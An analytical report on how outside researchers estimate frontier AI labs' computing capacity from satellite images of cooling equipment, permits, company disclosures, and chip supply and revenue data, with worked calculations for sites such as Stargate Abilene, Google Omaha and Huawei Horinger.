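# How reliable are outside estimates of AI computing capacity? Satellite images, supplier orders and official disclosures compared

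## What outsiders are trying to measure

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that a stock of specialized processors can perform in a given time. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), need it to run experiments, train new models and answer customers' requests. They publish little about how much they have, but investors, suppliers and governments want to know how much a given lab has now and will have in a year or two. Outsiders therefore estimate it from things a company cannot easily hide, such as a building visible in satellite images, or must report, such as a large lease.

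Most published estimates come from a handful of organizations, which are funded in different ways. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, gives its data away and also sells custom research and advice. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which follows more than 5,000 data centers, to cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes Vulcan, the company's commercial platform for tracking 886 data-center campuses in weekly satellite images. Investment bank analysts write for clients who invest, while the banks' other departments may earn fees from financing data-center construction.

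The estimators also borrow from one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) draws partly on SemiAnalysis for its estimates of how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI labs and other businesses. Agreement between the two organizations on those figures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### From an order to finished work

Capacity passes through several stages before it does a lab any good. The trail starts with paperwork. A supplier's order book holds the orders it has accepted and not yet delivered. A buyer's purchase obligations are future spending to which contracts bind it. In a channel check, an analyst asks suppliers, distributors or customers what they have ordered and when they expect it. Later stages leave other traces:

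| Stage | Where outsiders look | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered | Order books, purchase obligations, channel checks | Whether the buyer will take them all |
| Chips shipped | Revenue that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD report | Whether the chips are in a rack, a warehouse or a truck |
| Building finished | Satellite images, and permits for the plan | Whether the building has power |
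| Building energized | Utility filings, public-records requests, thermal images from drones | How many chips are inside |
| Chips running | Company statements, data on power draw | Who is using them |
| Capacity assigned to a lab | The lab's own figures, cloud contracts, press reports of cloud spending | How busy the chips are |
| Work done | Little beyond what the lab chooses to report | How much went into any one model |

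Chips may arrive before the data center is ready, or the data center may be finished before the chips arrive. Chip vendors book revenue on delivery, but the customer may be a server manufacturer, in which case the chips still have to be assembled into servers and installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, but acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence. One of its few reference points is CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months and later cut it to weeks. Hardware problems can also lengthen the lag for a whole generation of chips. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

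A satellite photograph can show that a building has a completed roof and a full row of cooling units, but not whether it has been energized, meaning that it is receiving power and can run its equipment. SynMax forecasts completion and maintains that energization follows closely, based on "common sense and field observation", but it has also added thermal drone flights to check. Warm exhaust is better evidence than a finished roof that a site is working.

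### Units of power and computing

Announcements usually describe data centers in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and much confusion comes from not knowing what the figure covers. For example, the figure for a block of 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 servers depends on which power use is counted.

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. According to Epoch AI's figures, each of these chips accounts for about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and the network, so the block needs 209 MW of IT power.

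Facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity is called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. With these defaults, the same 100,000 chips need about 251 MW of facility power at a hyperscaler's site, such as Google's or Amazon's, and about 293 MW at another company's. Companies more often publish average PUE, which is based on the energy used over a period. It is lower than peak PUE because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

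A site announced at 250 MW can hold about 120,000 of these chips if the figure refers to IT power, but about 85,000 if it refers to facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power across the 96 sites in its public database. Both figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

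Power says how much electricity the chips can draw, and chips differ in how much computing they do with it. For computing itself the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

A GB200 GPU equals about 2.53 H100e, so the block of 100,000 equals 253,000 H100e. Epoch AI (2026) calculates in a guide to its estimates that one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's data sheets normally list performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most uses, so an estimate based on that figure will be twice as high as it should be unless the figure is halved first.

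H100e measures theoretical peak performance, which chips rarely reach, and ignores memory and networking. But it accounts for differences in chip efficiency that a ranking by megawatts misses. The largest site in Epoch AI's database by IT power is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI lab runs in Memphis, has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. It has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are less efficient than Nvidia's newer ones.

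### Owners and users

The company that owns AI chips may not be the lab that uses them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. OpenAI gets its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A lab inside a larger company gets only some of its parent's chips, because the parent has other uses for them. Epoch AI's central estimates for Google at the end of 2025 are 4.98 million H100e owned, 3.42 million running, and 1.58 million available to Google DeepMind. The last figure has a 90 percent interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million, and much of that width comes from guesswork about how Google divides its chips.

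The worldwide figures narrow in the same way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100e of chips had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together probably had fewer than 4 million. The sales figure would therefore greatly overstate the frontier labs' capacity, even with a generous allowance for DeepMind and Meta.

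Capacity can also change users without any change visible in satellite images. Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, served xAI until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of its more than 220,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e). Such contracts are often secret, so Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

"Use" is an imprecise term. Epoch AI's estimates count chips as used by a lab if they are available to it, though some may be idle at any moment. It is also unclear whose capacity to count when a cloud company runs a lab's model for the cloud company's own customers. Including or excluding these chips changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by perhaps 10 to 25 percent.

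### The present, the future and what buyers want

An estimate of the present can be wrong about what exists. A forecast can be wrong about that too, and also about construction schedules, grid connections and chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a record of one site in Nebraska, contains both kinds of number. As of September 2026 it put the site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and it projected 395 MW and 904,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2028. Power grows by two thirds in that projection while computing more than quadruples. Most of the growth therefore rests on an assumption about which chips Google will install, and no photograph of the site today can test it. (The record also names Google DeepMind as the user, with the word "speculative" beside it.)

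Demand for computing is separate from supply. Orders, leases and requests for grid connections record what buyers have tried to secure, which may be more than they will use. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, as saying that speculation by developers had inflated the queues for grid connections across the United States, especially in Texas. A developer can ask several utilities for power but build at only one site, much as a buyer who fears a shortage can order the same chips twice. Large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large electricity customers, are one attempt to screen out such requests. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes these tariffs as taking shape around the country.

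Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows that a company's commitments can far exceed the capacity it already has. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It had spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes the risk that Anthropic must pay for the computing even if its customers leave. It would then hold capacity it does not need.

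Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took a much lower total from the same document. Such totals depend on which leases, cloud contracts and power deals are counted, and they don't show how many chips the company has.

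### How binding a disclosure is

An official disclosure is a figure that a company or public body itself publishes. Such figures serve as the check on outside estimates, but they do not all deserve the same trust. From most to least binding:

1. Audited filings. Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words.
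2. Prospectuses, which companies file before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's, from May 2026, puts the computing power of its two Memphis sites together at about 1 GW.
3. Earnings guidance. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in February 2026 that it expected just over half of its machine-learning computing to go to its cloud business that year.
4. Company web pages and reports. Crusoe, the developer of a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, gave the site's power and number of GPUs in an impact report, and OpenAI has published yearly power totals of its own.
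5. Executives' posts. Elon Musk has written several times on X about the Colossus sites.

The order reflects the legal consequences of a false statement. A company is liable for material misstatements in its annual report or prospectus, while US law gives more latitude to forecasts on an earnings call if the company attaches suitable warnings. Auditors check the financial statements, but they do not count the chips behind a capacity figure given in gigawatts.

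More binding sources often give less information. Nvidia's sentence has legal weight but contains no name or number. Alphabet's "just over half" could be a share of power, money or chips. Estimators therefore often have to take a chip count from a weak source and check it against a dollar figure from a strong one.

### The missing public inventory

For power plants, the US government does much of this work. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, publishes a monthly plant-by-plant inventory of generators from its Form 860M, and forecasters can check their estimates against it. Data centers still had no similar inventory in early December 2026, although the EIA had begun to address the gap. SynMax cites this gap in explaining why it built its own record.

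EIA ran an earlier trial with 50 data-center buildings and concluded that it would need a better list of sites and more cooperation from the industry before it could publish valid statistics (*2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results*, 2021). In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three new pilots and identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Participation was voluntary, according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted a mandatory annual survey.

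On November 27 the EIA proposed a national survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new Form EIA-872 would go once a year to about 1,400 respondents and cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the first survey would follow later that year. The notice does not state whether answering would be mandatory. Even if it were, the form would not be equivalent to Form EIA-860M, because the EIA would publish only aggregates and would collect data for the previous year. The results could correct a national total, but they would not show what one lab has in Abilene or whether a building due next spring is on schedule.

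The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes two other federal measures in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). It reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing loads to an existing form, number 861, and that federal regulators have approved a registry to which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more, a threshold that applies in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Meanwhile, even federally funded estimates draw on private data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a national study of data-center electricity, took input data from the commercial research firms Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation.

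## Reading a site's power from satellite images and permits

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors. Large cooling equipment therefore usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". Epoch AI has published its method for estimating power from such images, so outsiders can examine each step.

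### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search with written leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. If a lead names only a county, the analysts may scan free images of the area for large patches of cleared land. For example, they had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Images of the county showed a big clearing with buildings that matched ones in Indiana the analysts had already identified as Amazon's. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

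One site may consist of several buildings. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, so a figure for one "data center" can cover buildings in different parts of a town.

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like big boxes with flat roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends looking at the edges of the building to tell them apart. If only trucks and loading areas surround it, it is probably a warehouse. An AI data center has cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects it to the grid. Any one of these features can be misleading, so Epoch AI looks for them in combination.

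How much an analyst can recognize depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers:

| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Bare soil, then large rectangles | About 10 m | Warehouses and factories start the same way |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, metal frames and cables | 50 cm | It may serve a neighbor, and in China or the UAE it may be indoors |
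| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Their capacity may be lower than the site's peak load |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fan openings | 50 cm to recognize them, 30 cm to count fans reliably | Some air-cooled equipment looks similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Other chillers, cooled by water, usually stand indoors |

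The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images at 10-meter resolution, often enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting cooling fans usually requires sharper images, bought from companies such as Airbus or Vantor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Analysts therefore buy few of them. Epoch AI's construction history for Google's Omaha site begins in 2021 but lists only five high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026.

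### From fans to megawatts

The analyst next has to identify the site's type of cooling. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils filled with refrigerant and removes much less heat per fan. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted separate regressions for chillers and towers. These predict a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The input for air-cooled chillers is the number of fans, which is 24 per chiller at Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas.

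Two formulas turn the result into power:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of cooling units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{Facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat given off by power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity is therefore somewhat larger than IT power but smaller than facility power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. At a Google site, with the default peak PUE of 1.2, 100 MW of cooling capacity implies between 83 and 100 MW of IT power. The choice of overhead can therefore add only a little error. Most of the risk of error comes from the estimated capacity per unit and from the possibility that the operator has installed more cooling than it needs.

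Omaha offers a rare check on the capacity per unit. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The regression gives the seven towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. A permit document expresses their capacity in a different way, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute equal one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts:

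$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} = 48{,}160 \text{ tons}$$

$$48{,}160 \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by about half a percent, which is impressive for a count of fans in a photograph. But the permit is a less direct measurement than it may seem, because the heat a tower removes depends on both the flow of water and how much the water cools on its way through. The standard conversion assumes a drop of about 10 °F (5.6 °C). If Google runs the towers with a larger drop, they remove more heat than either estimate.

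An estimate of IT power can also be wrong even when the cooling capacity is correct. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula converts 210.5 MW of cooling to 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's record for the site lists only 79 MW per building. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may serve more than one building. The permit supports the cooling figure but does not test the conversion to IT power.

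### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value.

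The last range probably understates the error at new sites. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the largest error was originally higher, and that the analysts then tuned the model using both theoretical considerations and the reference data. A model tuned to fit a set of sites will usually fit them better than it fits new ones. A stronger test would tune the model on some sites and then predict others. The reference values are also partly estimates, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in them rather than in the model.

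Epoch AI also found that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a more useful guide. If the estimate for a site is 200 MW, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 143 and 280 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published when the database opened, said capacity could be estimated "within surprisingly narrow margins". These margins are narrow enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one, but too wide to show which of two sites is larger if their estimates are 200 and 250 MW.

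Adding up many sites partly cancels random errors, but not errors that the sites share. For example, if the regression overrates one kind of chiller, it will overrate every site that uses it.

### Where the method breaks down

The worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and applied the tower regression, which gave 1.5 GW. A rough check against floor area was enough to show them that this was unrealistic, and they later learned what the units were. The same mistake could go unnoticed at a site where the regressions for the two types of equipment gave closer results.

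Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover them, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Analysts have to rely instead on permits, company statements and other equipment on the site. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, which would reduce this gap in the model's coverage over time.

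Backup generators usually burn diesel, which pollutes the air, so local authorities normally require an air quality permit for them. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, so a permit for 40 generators of 3 MW would mean 120 MW of backup power. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole data center at its peak, in which case the total is a fair estimate of facility power. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power need an air permit too. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, an address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

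Epoch AI warns that backup generator capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak load, and that this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers. An analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate the power of those sites.

A permit also records a plan, which the company may change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. Builders can exceed their permits as well. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when the available permits covered 15. A new image can correct the estimate in both cases because it shows what is on the ground. But an image cannot show a building before construction starts, and some local governments don't put permits online, so outsiders don't know what is planned at those sites.

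### Reconciling the sources at Abilene

Given these weaknesses, an estimate based on several kinds of evidence is much more useful than one based only on a good photograph. Stargate Abilene is the best-documented example. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's power capacity. Some report the power directly, while others estimate it from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The site's substations and gas turbines provide more evidence. The six values range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

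That choice was a judgment about which sources to believe. The midpoint of the range is about 165 MW. If the highest value were right, every building of the same design would have 29 percent more power than the chosen figure.

Epoch AI generally trusts a power estimate based on a known number of chips more than one based on cooling, but it seldom knows the number of chips. Agreement between sources is most informative when their errors are independent. Two statements that originate with the developer count as one source, but counts of chillers and GPUs are largely independent, so a power estimate is more credible if both lead to it.

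### Horinger, a site with little to check against

Researchers rarely have that choice of evidence for Chinese sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an introduction to SemiAnalysis's data on China, points out that the country's largest data-center tenant files no annual report with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

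Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn from images in these conditions. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found dense cooling equipment on the roofs in the West and South zones. In the North zone, a picture from August 2026 showed one building with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four complete buildings in the other two zones.

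The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were operating. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between.

The 286 MW is the power the four buildings could support. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database's record for the site, adjusts for empty racks by multiplying that capacity by 76 percent. This is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. The result is about 217 MW, in line with the 216 MW the record projects for the end of December. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW. If Huawei had filled all the racks in those three, they would account for about 224 MW. Satellite images can't show whether Huawei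 fills its racks faster or slower than other operators in the zone.

Epoch AI based its opening date for the fourth building on a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, adding three months for Huawei to install the servers. Even here, the estimate relied on two official statements as well as the images, and neither statement is as informative as an American air permit.

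The chips add further uncertainty. Cottier and Bye estimate the computing capacity in operation at 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used 11 percent of all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, which they consider plausible. This check is weak, because 6 or 20 percent might have seemed plausible too.

### What an image cannot show

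In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of AI computing, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is difficult to tell from an image what type of chips a site has, how many there are, or how much power they use.

The federation's guide says that satellite images cannot show GPUs but can verify what a company has built, independently of its announcements, and can support broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this is not an outside assessment of the method.

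The reply is convincing for buildings but only partly convincing for computing. Heim and Pilz are right about chip type, because cooling equipment removes heat from old and new chips alike and so doesn't show which are installed. Epoch AI in effect accepts this, since it usually infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner has been buying. Dividing the site's power by the power per chip then gives the number of chips, so an error in the type also causes an error in the number.

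The images indicate how much heat a site could release, but not how much it releases on a given day. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count a tower's fans but cannot determine their speed. Thermal images might help. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the federation considers fine enough to show useful detail on buildings. But the federation's guide treats this as a subject for future research and reports no power estimate made from thermal images.

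It can also be unclear whether a data center runs AI at all. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to other work. They accept that cooling might reveal which sites run AI, but expect that a government could hide the difference fairly easily. They are concerned with states that cheat on a treaty, whereas most companies have no reason to disguise their chillers. At Horinger, the difference in cooling was clear enough to exclude a whole zone. Identifying AI sites this way is still an inference, because dense cooling shows that the servers draw a lot of power, not what they compute.

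### How much of the world the database covers

These methods apply only to sites that somebody has found. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the calculation compares two uncertain numbers, the capacity at the known sites and a world total based on chip sales.

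The database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which Epoch AI said held about 15 percent of the computing capacity delivered to customers. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and the total has since reached 96. The 15 percent was a share of chips delivered, so it is not strictly comparable with the later percentage, which is a share of chips deployed, a smaller total.

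Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, so its database is not a random sample. With some exceptions, it leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a significant amount of AI computing capacity.

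Many data centers would be recognizable in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI treaties (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), estimates that the smallest data center satellites can practically detect uses about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a small building. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one fits into a 12-meter container.

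The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit is weak. It comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four had between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the test provides little evidence about sites just under the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Between 10 and 100 MW, sites are hard to find mainly because of the labor and cost of searching. Below 10 MW, the visible signs of a data center become less distinct.

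Dividing the database's total by 0.46 to estimate the world's AI computing capacity would be circular. Epoch AI obtained the 46 percent by comparing its sites with its estimate of chips sold, so the division only returns that estimate. Any world figure that includes the unseen sites has to start from the chips.

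## Counting chips from supplier orders and shipments

Nearly every high-end AI chip made outside China passes through the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company, so outsiders can estimate world production without finding data centers. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on 300-millimeter wafers. It then mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. An analyst can estimate the number of chips from the amount of packaging, the amount of memory or the money buyers paid, and then compare the results.

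### From packaging wafers to chips

The usual calculation starts with packaging:

$$\text{chips} = \text{CoWoS wafers} \times \text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}$$

Yield is the share of packages that work. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from the trade press and analysts and draws a straight line between them. The figures are 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

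Nvidia's output in the last quarter of 2025 makes a good example, because estimates of the memory supply exist for the same quarter. Packaging capacity averaged about 66,000 wafers a month, or 198,000 for the quarter. Nvidia's share over the whole year was about 58.5 percent. The number of packages per wafer is a matter of geometry. The B300, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip at the time, has two logic dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each and eight memory stacks of 121. With some room around them they fill a square about 53 millimeters on a side, and about 16 such squares fit on the wafer. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older CoWoS process at 95 to 99 percent and assumes a slightly lower one for Nvidia's newer chips, so 93 percent is a reasonable guess:

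$$198{,}000 \times 0.585 \times 16 \times 0.93 \approx 1.72 \text{ million chips}$$

The memory gives a second answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's HBM sales came to $11.2 billion that quarter, and the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share for the year at 68 percent. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, which cost $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. The yield enters again because a failed package takes its memory with it:

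$$\frac{\$11.2 \text{ billion} \times 0.68 \times 0.93}{\$4{,}320} \approx 1.64 \text{ million chips}$$

The two results are within 5 percent of each other, but the inputs are too uncertain to expect such close agreement. HBM costs between $10 and $20 per gigabyte, according to Epoch AI, and that range alone would put the second result anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5 million. The example also treats every Nvidia chip as a B300, when more than a third of the chips sold that quarter were other models.

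A more basic problem is that Epoch AI derived the 58.5 percent share from its own estimate of chips sold, by calculating how many wafers they must have used. Multiplying by that share therefore mostly returns the original estimate. Other analysts' figures offer some support. For 2024, JP Morgan put Nvidia's use at 192,000 CoWoS wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, with JP Morgan at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000. JP Morgan's figure may include chips for Meta, because it counts everything made for Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, and all these analysts depend on the same few reports about TSMC's capacity.

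Analysts also have to start their count from whichever input was scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity around the turn of 2025, but only 83 to 86 percent from the second quarter on. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97 percent at the end of 2025. An analyst who assumed that packaging lines were running at full capacity would have estimated chip output about right in early 2025, but up to a fifth too high by December.

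Chips leave the packaging line weeks before they are sold, so Epoch AI assigns two thirds of a quarter's packaging to the quarter before. Because this timing adds error to any single quarter, Epoch AI advises readers to trust its annual totals over its quarterly ones.

### From revenue to chips

Dividing revenue by price is simpler, and for Nvidia it works fairly well. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and usually hints at how much came from each chip generation. Epoch AI splits the revenue by model and divides each part by an estimated average price. The method's weakness is the price estimate, which for GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 servers ranges from $38,000 to $49,000, so $10 billion of sales could mean anywhere from 204,000 to 263,000 chips.

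Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and the equivalent of 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low, and Epoch AI offers several explanations without settling on one. The Hopper estimate is closer, but this is weak evidence of the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had raised the Hopper prices in the model partly in response to Huang's statement. Epoch AI later found a bug in its Nvidia code, which had used higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025 and so underestimated the number of chips.

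When a company reports no chip revenue, errors can be much larger. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The analysts started from two large campuses and guessed what share of Amazon's total those campuses held. A month later, Amazon said it had 1.4 million.

Google's TPUs fall between these cases, because Google buys them from Broadcom and Broadcom reports revenue. For the fiscal quarter from February to early May 2026, Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue. Its management expected networking chips to make up about 40 percent of that, which leaves $6.42 billion for custom processors. Epoch AI assumed that 85 percent of the remainder came from Google, or $5.46 billion. The analysts estimate what a TPU costs to make, add a guess at Broadcom's margin, and get a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. If Google had bought nothing else:

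$$\frac{\$5.46 \text{ billion}}{\$12{,}000} \approx 455{,}000 \text{ TPUs}$$

Epoch AI then allowed for cheaper chip models and shifted the result to the calendar quarter, which gave an estimate of 441,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 261,000 to 628,000. Only the first two numbers in the calculation came from Broadcom.

Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second quarter, and that the combined computing power of its shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Average computing power per chip rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e, so the estimate depends on which TPUs Broadcom was making as well as how many.

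The total in H100e is probably more reliable than the number of chips. At Epoch AI's median prices, Google pays about $5,200 per H100e for the TPUv7 and about $4,400 for the older v6e. If analysts overestimate the share of newer chips, they will count too few chips but overestimate the average computing power per chip, and the two errors will largely cancel in the H100e total.

### Assigning the chips to buyers

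A supplier's revenue shows that it sold chips, but identifying the buyers takes other evidence, sometimes from a chance disclosure. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta had to report that it paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024. Epoch AI subtracted this from Broadcom's revenue from custom AI processors, which it estimates at $8 to $8.5 billion. Broadcom had only two large customers for these chips that year, so the remaining $7 to $7.5 billion must have come from Google.

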